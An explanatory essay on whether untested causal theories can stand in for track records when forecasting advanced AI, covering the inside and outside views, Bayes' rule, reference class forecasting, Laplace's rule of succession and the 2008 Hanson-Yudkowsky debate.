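# Can untested theory stand in for evidence when judging unprecedented technologies such as advanced AI?

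## What does it mean to reason about something that has never happened?

Most forecasts rest on a record of similar events. A builder can estimate how long a new kitchen will take by looking up how long the last thirty took. The engineers who planned the first flight to the Moon had no record of earlier Moon flights, so they computed the rocket's path from the laws of motion and what they knew about its parts.

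Both methods work well in suitable cases, but they are hard to apply to a technology that has no track record and that nobody understands as well as engineers understand rockets. Advanced artificial intelligence is now the most debated example. Someone who expects machines to surpass human thinking and then change the world within a few years is relying on a theory about what intelligence does, and someone who expects slow change usually is too. Neither can check their theory against the event, because the event has not happened.

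The most direct argument about how to reason in this position took place in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson relied on patterns that economists had found in past growth, while Yudkowsky relied on a causal account of how intelligence works. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

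### Records and causes

A *sample* is a set of observed cases of the kind of event in question, such as the builder's thirty kitchens. A *reference class* is the group of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the new one to base a frequency on. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within that group. If six of the thirty kitchens took more than two months, the base rate of taking that long is one in five.

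In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to hand in a finished draft. The estimates clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Fox had known this when he made his own estimate, which was still in line with the others. The team finished the book eight years later.

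Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the two ways of forecasting in this story the *inside view* and the *outside view*. The inside view is a forecast based on the causes at work in the particular case, such as the number of chapters and the pace of writing. The outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, without modeling the details of this one. Kahneman calls the match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke, and doesn't treat it as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that a forecaster can use a well-chosen reference class to find roughly where the answer lies, then adjust the estimate up or down for the details of the case. Fox rated the team a little below average, so its forecast should have been slightly worse than the base rate.

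Engineers have used the inside view successfully, although stories like this one have made it sound like wishful thinking. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), one character points out that very few of the possible arrangements of metal, tubes and explosive fuel will land on the Moon, so whoever built the first one that did must have known beforehand which would work. The other character, a fictional Plato, replies that the engineers assume each screw will behave as screws have always behaved, and his opponent agrees. The inside view therefore also draws on records, but these are records of parts, and the forecaster has to explain how the parts fit together. Because the calculation relies on parts behaving as they have before, a computed path holds only for a rocket whose engines burn as planned, and anyone who wants to know how often engines fail has to count failures.

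The line between the outside view and the inside view is blurred. In a comment under *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson describes a continuum on which forecasters differ in the *abstractions* they use. An abstraction is a description that leaves out most of a thing's details so that it can be compared with other things. Outside views mostly use surface features that are widely known to be useful, while inside views use features deeper in the mechanism. A builder who takes a week off the average time for a kitchen because this one is small has already moved slightly toward the inside view.

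An *untested theory* is a causal account that nobody has yet checked against the kind of event it predicts, although people may have checked its parts elsewhere. By this definition, the computed path of the first moon rocket was an untested theory, and a very good one, because its parts were mechanics that astronomers had relied on for centuries. Many untested theories lack such support, so calling a theory untested does not show how far to trust it.

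### How evidence moves a belief

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining what a forecaster believed at the start with what the forecaster has since observed. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds that a hypothesis is true before considering the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

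For the textbook team, the hypothesis is that it will never finish. Fox's 40 percent gives prior odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Suppose the team then misses its first deadline, and that 60 percent of the teams that eventually give up miss their first deadline, compared with 20 percent of the teams that finish (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, so the probability of never finishing rises from 40 percent to about 67 percent.

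Counting teams gives the same answer. Of 100 such teams, 40 will give up, and 24 of those will miss the first deadline. The other 60 will finish, and 12 of those will miss it. So 36 teams will miss the first deadline, and 24 of them, or two thirds, will give up.

The rule follows from the more familiar version of Bayes' theorem. A reader commenting on *The Outside View's Domain* stated that version, which says that the probability of a hypothesis given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Dividing this expression for the hypothesis by the same expression for its negation cancels the constant of proportionality. The same reader complained that a pure outside view stops at the first factor, taking the base rate as the answer without multiplying it by the second. This is a little unfair to Kahneman, who recommends adjusting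 from the base rate, but it does describe one way people misuse his advice.

With textbook teams, a researcher could find both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio by counting past cases. Without other teams to count, the rule is still valid, but the forecaster has to take the prior odds from some looser comparison and the likelihood ratio from a theory about which outcomes produce which early signs. A second forecaster might believe that careful teams miss early deadlines and then finish, while slapdash teams meet them and later collapse. On that theory, a missed deadline might be half as likely from a team that will never finish as from one that will. The likelihood ratio is then one half, the odds go from 2 to 3 down to 1 to 3, and the probability of never finishing falls to 25 percent. The two forecasters started with the same prior odds, saw the same event and made no mistake in the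 arithmetic, but one ended at 67 percent and the other at 25. They could quickly settle the disagreement if they had records of a hundred past teams.

### Similar in what respect?

Nobody can forecast from a record without first judging which cases are alike, so even a careful person who prefers records to theories wherever records exist still has to rely on judgment.

The philosopher David Hume raised the underlying problem in 1739, and Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument using Hume's own example. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people, so they expect the next similar piece to nourish them too. This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot support the principle, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot support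 it either, since we would have to assume the principle to argue from past experience to the future. Hume concluded that people draw conclusions about new cases from past ones out of custom, a habit of mind. Philosophers have offered many replies, and a good number have decided that the problem has no solution.

This argument does not stop people from relying on experience, and it does not favour records over theories, or the reverse. The engineer needs the Uniformity Principle for every screw just as the builder needs it for every kitchen. The difficulty for a forecaster is deciding which cases are similar. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) quotes a definition of the outside view that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published in 1993, in which the forecaster looks at the statistics of cases "chosen to be similar in relevant respects". Fox chose teams that had developed a curriculum from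 scratch, and few people would dispute that choice. But he could also have chosen all textbooks, or all projects that a ministry of education had supported, and he would probably have got different numbers.

A reader's comment under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* gives the example of a hiker who meets a bear. Bears are land mammals, most of which are not dangerous, but they are also carnivorous predators, most of which are. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, the subject of Hájek's (2007) paper *The reference class problem is your problem too*. The hiker can use records about bears in particular. Someone who meets the first animal of its kind has no such records and must reason from its features, such as its teeth.

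Yudkowsky's dialogue is an extreme case of this problem. In the *Phaedo*, Plato argues that life must follow death as waking follows sleep, and that souls therefore survive. In Yudkowsky's version, the opponent asks why life should not be like a candle, which burns out and does not relight the next day. Each comparison picks out a real resemblance, but no amount of further data about sleepers or candles would help anyone decide between them.

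In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view is available when one can open a statistical paper or ask an expert and find out what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. A novel event has no such record, so people have to decide for themselves which past cases are relevant, and he suspected that they mostly remember the ones that suit their thesis. This warning seems right, but it applies to anyone who collects analogies, including those who use them to support a causal theory.

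So even the plainest use of records involves a little theory. The builder leaves kitchens in historic houses out of her average because she believes that permits cause delays. Unlike someone forecasting a novel event, she can check that belief against the thirty kitchens she has on file. If the ones that needed permits did not run late, she can put them back in the average.

### Three senses of "unprecedented"

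People use the word "unprecedented" for at least three situations, and they leave a forecaster with very different amounts to work with.

Sometimes there is no past case to reason from. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagines an observer watching the universe before life began. For nine billion years stars formed and burned out, and the longest-burning stars passed nothing on to later ones. Then, on at least one planet, something began to copy itself. No earlier trend suggested that this would happen. Yudkowsky does not claim that he would have predicted it, and he adds that an observer who noticed the first replicator might have expected it to spread no further than the walls of its tidal pool.

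Sometimes there is *one case*. The usual example is the evolution of human intelligence. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth that has become able to do science and build industry. A single case proves that something is possible, but it is much harder to say what else it can support.

Sometimes there are *many cases of the parts and none of the whole*, as with the moon rocket, a computer chip that engineers verify before it is manufactured, or a bridge with a new design. How accurate a forecast can be depends on how well people understand the parts and whether they know how the parts combine. Engineers know both for a bridge. For a society, an economy or a mind, the parts may be familiar, but how they combine is mostly conjecture.

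Advanced AI is unprecedented in all three senses, depending on what one asks about it. As of late 2026, no machine surpasses people at every kind of thinking, and no AI system has run a research programme without human direction. Nobody has therefore observed an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in machine capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Yudkowsky credits the idea to I. J. Good, who described a feedback loop in which a smart mind makes itself smarter. Humans are the only case we have for studying how general intelligence of any kind arises and what it does next. Evidence about the parts is now plentiful. People watch AI systems write software, work on mathematical problems and carry out long computer tasks every day, and AI companies use such systems to help build the next ones, under human direction. Hanson and Yudkowsky had almost none of this evidence in 2008.

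The claim that AI is unprecedented is therefore too broad to settle which method to use. Another reader of *The Outside View's Domain* distinguished the question of how powerful AI can become from the question of how much progress an individual or small team will make towards building it. The reader was less sure that the outside view suited the first question, but thought it suited the second. Many small teams have had large ambitions, and their results are on record.

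## How far can records of past cases reach?

The best evidence for trusting records comes from ordinary work that many people have done before. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days but took 55.5, an average that excludes four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 11 of the 37 met their own date. The students had also given a date that assumed everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met even that.

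In a classroom survey, students told the same psychologists that they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. But when another group thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71 percent of their remarks were about plans for the task and only 7 percent were about past experience.

The psychologists then tried to make students use their past experience. They gave 123 of them a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group recalled this and then described a plausible way they could end up finishing this assignment at their usual time.

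| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled it and linked it to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling the past made almost no difference to students' predictions. Linking it to the task removed the optimism, but the errors stayed about the same size because students now guessed too late about as often as too early. A student who copied the record would also have done badly. The students remembered finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished this assignment almost three days before a one-week deadline and almost five days before a two-week one. The experiments are good evidence that people are too optimistic about their own work, but weaker evidence that a base rate gives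 the right answer for a particular person and task.

### Reference class forecasting

Planners of large building projects are optimistic too, at far greater cost. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for railways, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, after inflation. Forecasters had not improved in seventy years. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of such projects, turned Kahneman's advice into a procedure, *reference class forecasting*, with three steps:

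1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a real comparison.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg and the consultants Cowi collected data on 172 completed road projects for the British Department for Transport. Eighty percent of the projects had overrun by 32 percent or less. A planner who estimates a motorway at £100 million and will accept one chance in five of overspending should therefore budget £132 million. If the planner will accept an even chance, £115 million is enough. The planner doesn't have to foresee the flood or strike that will cause the overrun. Managers may add a smaller margin only if they can show that they estimate costs better than their colleagues did on these projects.

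Reference class forecasting seems to have helped. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* compares 107 major projects and finds that the average overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent after the method was introduced. Other things may have changed between the earlier and later projects. A bigger budget is also easier to keep to, although the planners did want budgets they could keep to.

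Flyvbjerg blames cost overruns in infrastructure projects partly on honest optimism and partly on promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval. Basing forecasts on past overruns corrects for both, so the method looks very good beside a promoter's estimate. It is much less clear how the method would compare with a forecaster who has a sound causal model and nothing to gain from the answer, and this matters for any wider use of the infrastructure record.

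Even here, much depends on the class of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects in 126 countries across 23 types, some of which appear below.

| Project type | Number of projects | Average overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
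| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT projects and dams have nearly the same average cost overrun, but a dam is twice as likely to exceed its budget by more than half. The IT average must therefore come from a minority of projects that went enormously over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that solar farms and other projects built from repeated identical units carry a finite, predictable risk, while the risk in other types is "infinite and unpredictable". Even with records of thousands of projects of those other types, a planner may find that one new disaster shifts the average.

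### Borrowing a class for a new technology

Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting most strongly for projects that are new to the people planning them but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro. He concedes that the right class of past cases is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and that a forecaster who relies on past cases may miss an outcome more extreme than any of them.

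Fusion power is a current example, since there is no fleet of fusion power stations from which to collect data on overruns. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), planners in programmes such as Britain's STEP instead use data from fission plants, large scientific facilities such as CERN, space missions and major transport schemes. It is an open question whether the risks in those fields carry over to fusion, but the standard treats this mix of projects as the only practical option for now.

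The averages in the table show how much a cost forecast depends on the mixture. Suppose engineers estimate that a fusion plant will cost £10 billion (an invented figure). It will cost £22 billion if it overruns like the average nuclear power plant, £16 billion if it overruns like the average aerospace project, and £13.9 billion if it overruns like the average railway. Data from another thousand railways would make the last figure more precise, but wouldn't help anyone decide whether a fusion plant is like a railway.

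### Hanson's growth series

Hanson went much further and used the history of the whole economy as his record. In the 2008 debate he listed perhaps four times when a much faster kind of growth had appeared with little warning. Animal brains arrived about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he works through the numbers for the last three.

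While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years. The population doubled between eight and nine times, or about once every quarter of a million years.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | (not estimated) |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

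Hanson then supposes that the next jump will resemble the last two. Growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and the world economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. By his count, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so a new jump may already be overdue. He thinks the most likely cause is a machine that can replace human labour, since labour is the most productive input in the economy.

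The division doesn't quite work. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Hanson probably started from a shorter figure. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* he estimates that the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years. Dividing six years by 60 gives about five weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives about nine days. But on that estimate industry is 150 times faster than farming, not 60, so the range for the next era narrows to between nine days and two weeks.

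Hanson's forecasts have changed a good deal. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. Two years later, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) put it in days. Very little new history had accumulated in between, so most of the change must have come from how he modelled the history he already had.

There are also very few past speed-ups. If Hanson is right that they and the next one all come from a single distribution, the next is equally likely to be the smallest, middle or largest of the three. It therefore has only one chance in three of landing between the two past values, 60 and 250. Hanson suggests, more speculatively, that two earlier transitions fall in the same range. Counting them raises the chance to three in five.

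He was fairly modest about it. In a comment to Yudkowsky, he gave a probability between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had, so a failure would bring him "one or two bits of surprise". (An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of a quarter carries two.) His later post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* also openly assumes that the next era and transition will be comparable with earlier ones in the number of doublings, the sharpness of the change and the size of the speed-up.

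Critics have attacked both the data and the choice of trend. Nobody measured world output in the Stone Age, and Hanson's series tracks brain size in one era, human population in another and economic output in a third. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built his own statistical model of long-run growth called the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument. He also warned that a modeller can fit any curve to the data, even the Manhattan skyline, by treating every miss as an error without specifying what errors to expect. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found it unclear whether to extend the long acceleration or the slower growth of recent decades. Yudkowsky objected that human minds had produced the trend, so a forecaster can't extend it past the point where something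 else does the thinking.

None of the research on theses and railways tests this kind of extrapolation. Flyvbjerg compares a project with finished ones, while Hanson extends a curve, and people call both methods the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected to such usage in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He argued that people had stretched the term from reference class forecasting to trend lines, loose analogies, deference to experts and much else, and could then credit an analogy with the reputation that reference classes had earned in experiments. He asked them to drop the phrase and name their method. By that standard, Hanson's forecast is a trend extrapolation from two to four jumps.

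### When every trial so far has failed

A record may also contain many attempts and no success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule that covers this case. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace derived this *rule of succession* by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* trials with no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Before the first trial, it is one half. The forecaster begins as though she had already seen one success and one failure.

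Laplace's rule gives far too high a starting probability for a difficult research goal. AI research got its name in 1956, and by 2026 researchers had not built a machine that could do all the intellectual work people do. If each year counts as a trial, a forecaster using the rule in 1956 would have given such a machine a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 98.6 percent chance of arriving within seventy years.

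Tom Davidson's 2021 report on what he calls semi-informative priors, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, lets the forecaster choose a different start. If *p* is the chance of success on the first trial, then after *n* failures the chance on the next one is

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to 1/300 is like starting with 300 observed trials and a single success. After seventy more failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, so the chance of another failure is 369/370. If the failures continue, that chance rises to 370/371 the year after and to 378/379 in the tenth year. Most terms cancel when these ten fractions are multiplied, leaving a 369/379, or 97.4 percent, chance of no success in ten years. The chance of at least one success is therefore 2.6 percent.

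| First-trial chance *p* | Chance of success in the first 70 years, as seen at the start | Chance in the next 10 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 98.6% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 6.5% | 0.9% |

In the lower rows, the seventy years of evidence barely change the estimate. With *p* at 1/1000, they reduce the chance for the next year only from 1/1000 to 1/1070, so the result is close to the *p* the forecaster started with. She might base *p* on how often other research fields have reached comparably ambitious goals, but she would then still have to pick a reference class.

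The definition of a trial matters as much. Suppose a trial is a fixed amount of research instead of a year, sized so that the past seventy years contain seventy trials. If the field does as much research in the next ten years as it did in those seventy, the next decade also contains seventy trials, and with *p* still at 1/300 the chance of success in that decade rises from 2.6 percent to 16 percent. Both versions ignore partial progress, so a field whose systems now write software gets the same forecast as one that has produced nothing useful in seventy years.

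### Many classes at once

Hájek argues in his 2007 paper that the reference class problem, which the hiker faced with the bear, also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Anyone who wants probabilities to guide belief has to say which features of the case count.

One response is to try many reference classes and see how much the estimates differ. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) did this for the forecast that a superhuman AI system will cause human extinction by 2070. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and offers the results as priors to be adjusted for other arguments.

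Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to a comparison with the arrival of an unusually intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out in the period after humans reached them, which suggests a prior of 50 percent. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no other ape that has driven a species to extinction. Averaging over all eight lowers the figure to 6.25 percent, and averaging over about 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11 percent. All three calculations use the same extinctions and differ only in whether humans are classed on their own, as great apes, or as primates.

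He also counts past inventions that looked threatening, none of which has ended humanity. Using a relative of Laplace's rule that starts from half a success and half a failure, he estimates the chance that the next one causes extinction at about 0.6 percent if inventions are counted individually and 6.3 percent if they are counted by category. He also calculates that the true rate could be as high as about 5.5 percent for single inventions, or about 49 percent for categories, before a record this clean would have less than a 1 percent chance of occurring. By this standard, humanity's survival so far does not rule out a one-in-three chance of extinction from each new category of dangerous invention.

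Combining the classes also requires a judgment about how to average them. The ordinary average of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, because the larger number dominates. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent. Over a fifty-year period, Freitas-Groff gets 3.75 percent with an ordinary average of his classes and 0.03 percent with a geometric mean, a difference of more than a hundredfold. Single estimates range from zero to 67 percent. Depending on how he interprets and combines them, the prior for extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For the share of present human resources that AI would come to control, the range is 5 to 60 percent.

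Sceptics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that extinction by AI has a suitable reference class. Freitas-Groff replies that even with many classes available, some are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Anyone who is very worried, for instance, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. He adds that the range still excludes some views as starting points, because most of his classes support neither a chance of extinction above one half nor treating the risk as negligible.

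This reply is fair, but the limits of the range depend a good deal on his weights, since some single classes lie well outside it. The range is more useful for working out how much other evidence an extreme view needs. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts at 1 in 6 and ends at 95 percent must have evidence that is 95 times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs a ratio of about 190,000. Nobody has a record of superhuman AI systems from which to calculate such a ratio, so the forecaster has to get it from a theory of what those systems would do.

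## Can a causal theory take over where the record ends?

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a causal theory can take over where the record ends, but that it will support only rough conclusions. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson had suggested they check whether the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his ideas about intelligence ought to produce numbers.

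Yudkowsky argued in *The Weak Inside View*, one of the posts he and Hanson collected, that a forecaster should choose a method based on what she knows about the causes.

| What the forecaster faces | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that each behave predictably | Calculate the outcome | The first moon rocket |
| Many past cases with similar causes, and optimistic planners | Outside view | A software project |
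| A new thing, with different causes at work | Weak inside view | AI that designs better AI |

With the *weak inside view*, the forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, on questions where one answer has much more support than the others. Yudkowsky thought his theory was strong enough to support the claim that progress should speed up at some point, but too weak to show that the doubling time would halve.

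The scheme works only if the forecaster can tell which row she is in, and people usually feel that what they are planning is new. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato asks whether every software manager will claim that his project is as unlike other software projects as a cat is unlike a human. His opponent calls such managers fools, but that does not help a forecaster recognise a real exception. Hanson expected people to make the same excuse about AI, and reminded his readers that people had said the old rules did not apply to dotcom companies.

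Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a better guide, which is that records become less reliable when the new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other. One sign is that everybody proposes a different "obvious" reference class. Even then, as Plato points out in the dialogue, an outside view can be a poor estimate and still the best one available. The post *Model Combination and Adjustment* sorts forecasting problems in much the same way. It treats the weak inside view as one proposal for the hard cases and calls the question unsettled.

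### When the causes of a trend change

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months. In 2008 he accepted extending the trend to 2015. But, as with Hanson's growth series, he objected to extending it past the point where machines far more intelligent than people would do the work, because the trend's pace presumably depended partly on how fast human engineers think.

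In 2013 he restated this warning using an argument that the economist Robert Lucas had published in 1976. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. The pattern came from years when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation, and it seemed to show that accepting more inflation would reduce unemployment. But when the Federal Reserve stopped restraining inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and changed their behaviour, and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

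The *Lucas critique* holds that economists should predict the effect of a new policy by modeling things the policy leaves alone, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and working out from these how people will respond. They should not rely on a pattern that the policy itself can disturb. In Yudkowsky's version, the growth in chip performance is like the Phillips curve, and replacing human engineers with machines is like the change in policy.

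He illustrated the point with some deliberately naive arithmetic. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every eighteen months, and that the researchers then start running on computers themselves. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third takes four and a half, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

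After 36 months, the speed would be infinite. If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the speed would become infinite after only 18/ln 2 months, or about 26.

Yudkowsky didn't believe this as a forecast, since physics sets limits, but he did believe that progress would be faster than the old trend. The trend would continue unchanged only if chips became harder to design at exactly the rate their designers became more capable. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested something like this in 2001, when Yudkowsky questioned him about a graph that extended Moore's law to computers a billion times as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil answered on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

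Yudkowsky's own paper raises the sceptical objection that nobody has ever measured the "difficulty" of chip design, whereas anyone can count transistors. He answers with an extreme case. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and all the thinking a human could do between Socrates' birth and Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. He finds it hard to believe that such minds would still need eighteen months to produce the next chip.

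The researchers might still need much of that time. Suppose, with invented figures, that they spend nine of the eighteen months thinking and nine building and testing, and that only the thinking gets faster. A doubling then takes at least nine months, however fast they think. Progress speeds up, as Yudkowsky predicted, but never to more than twice its original rate, so there is no explosion. He mentions in passing that the speed of tools and sensors matters too. His argument gives good reason to expect faster progress, but how much faster depends on quantities that nobody had measured.

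There was also little record of how well this kind of reasoning performs. In 2008 Yudkowsky wondered how often a weak inside view had beaten the extension of a trend when the two disagreed, and he could not think of a historical case. The Phillips curve comes close, but the curve's failure was already visible by the time Lucas published his paper.

### Hanson's hammer

Hanson replied the next day that Yudkowsky had framed the choice badly. All reasoning uses abstractions, he argued, and which features matter depends on the purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, we need its length, the mass of its head and the energy lost in the recoil. To work out how much effort it takes to carry, we need its volume and mass. If we want to hang it on a wall as decoration, we look at its texture and colour.

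Calling one feature "deep" and another "surface" means little until we know the purpose. If a mask has the same texture and colour as a hammer, the resemblance is superficial when we are packing a toolbox, but it is what matters when we are decorating a wall. Hanson wanted to ask which abstractions had proved useful for which purposes.

For AI, Hanson chose the abstractions of growth economics. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a system's capacity depends mainly on what it knows, and its growth speeds up because it has found a stronger way to turn its gains into further growth. Economists had studied such systems for decades, and thousands of researchers had tried out the abstractions on other cases, a process Hanson calls *vetting*. Yudkowsky's central abstraction was *optimization*, roughly the power of a process to hit a small target among a huge number of possibilities. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky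 had developed it largely by himself, few other analysts had adopted it, and nobody had shown that it worked on a variety of events.

Hanson thought this explained their largest disagreement. He gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10 percent. They disagreed much less about trends in general. Hanson wrote that they agreed that long-term historical trends suggest what will happen, but not strongly.

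Robin Hanson turned the preference for vetted ideas into a rule in *Test Near, Apply Far*, a December 2008 post that Yudkowsky later quoted at length. Hanson argued that inventing theories is far too easy, and that the important task is finding out which ones are useful. This is easiest with subjects we already know well, so to understand something distant and unfamiliar, we have little choice but to use ideas that have worked on familiar things. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on other questions.

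One reader objected that physics had worked the other way round, since Newton and Einstein could test their theories more easily far away, and people applied them close to home once measurements improved. This is a good objection to the title but a weaker one to the advice, because astronomers had measured the planets' positions very carefully. The planets were therefore "near" in Hanson's sense, meaning that people knew a lot about them.

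### Where abstractions come from

Yudkowsky accepted that everyone uses abstractions, but asked how people choose them. Hanson had said that volume and mass mattered for a hammer in a toolbox. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either, and it would be very annoying to carry in a toolbox. As soon as we imagine trying to fit it in, we see that shape matters too. Yudkowsky concluded that people make and correct such lists of what matters by picturing a process.

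He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to note that Socrates is human and that other humans have died after drinking it. The other is to study his biochemistry and predict that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. Someone who knew enough about how organic molecules behave could make the second prediction without having seen anyone drink hemlock.

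The hemlock example shows that a causal theory can predict cases the record doesn't cover. But like the moon rocket, it is a favourable case, because people had already tested the parts of the theory. In 2008 nobody knew nearly as much about the parts of a mind, or about how changing them would change what the mind can do.

Yudkowsky made a more damaging point about vetting itself: an abstraction can fit the data without the data telling us much about it. He read some of the economics that readers had recommended and found an influential model in which people make new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, *N* ideas give

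*N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2) / 6

possible combinations. A hundred ideas give 161,700, and a thousand give about 166 million. There are soon far more possible ideas than anyone could explore, so growth depends on the number of explorers.

According to Yudkowsky, the model then uses only that last conclusion. If so, growth figures that fit the model don't show whether people combine ideas in threes. A model in which they combine pairs would fit just as well, and so would one that simply assumed ideas are plentiful. He called such abstractions *underconstrained*. He also warned that he might have misread the economists. Even if the model does have this flaw, that doesn't support his own theory.

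He found the same problem in Moore's law. At least three descriptions fit its history, but they lead to different predictions once the researchers are software running on the newest chips.

| What determines chip performance | What happens when researchers run on the newest chips |
|---|---|
| The passage of time | The old trend continues |
| Investment in factories and research | It depends on what happens to investment |
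| The work of researchers who think at a certain speed | The trend speeds up |

Human brains ran at much the same speed throughout the history of Moore's law, so the record cannot show what happens when that speed changes, no matter how many years it covers. This weakens the case for simply extending the curve. It also means Yudkowsky could not use the curve to confirm the third description, so he had to defend it by arguing that the first was absurd.

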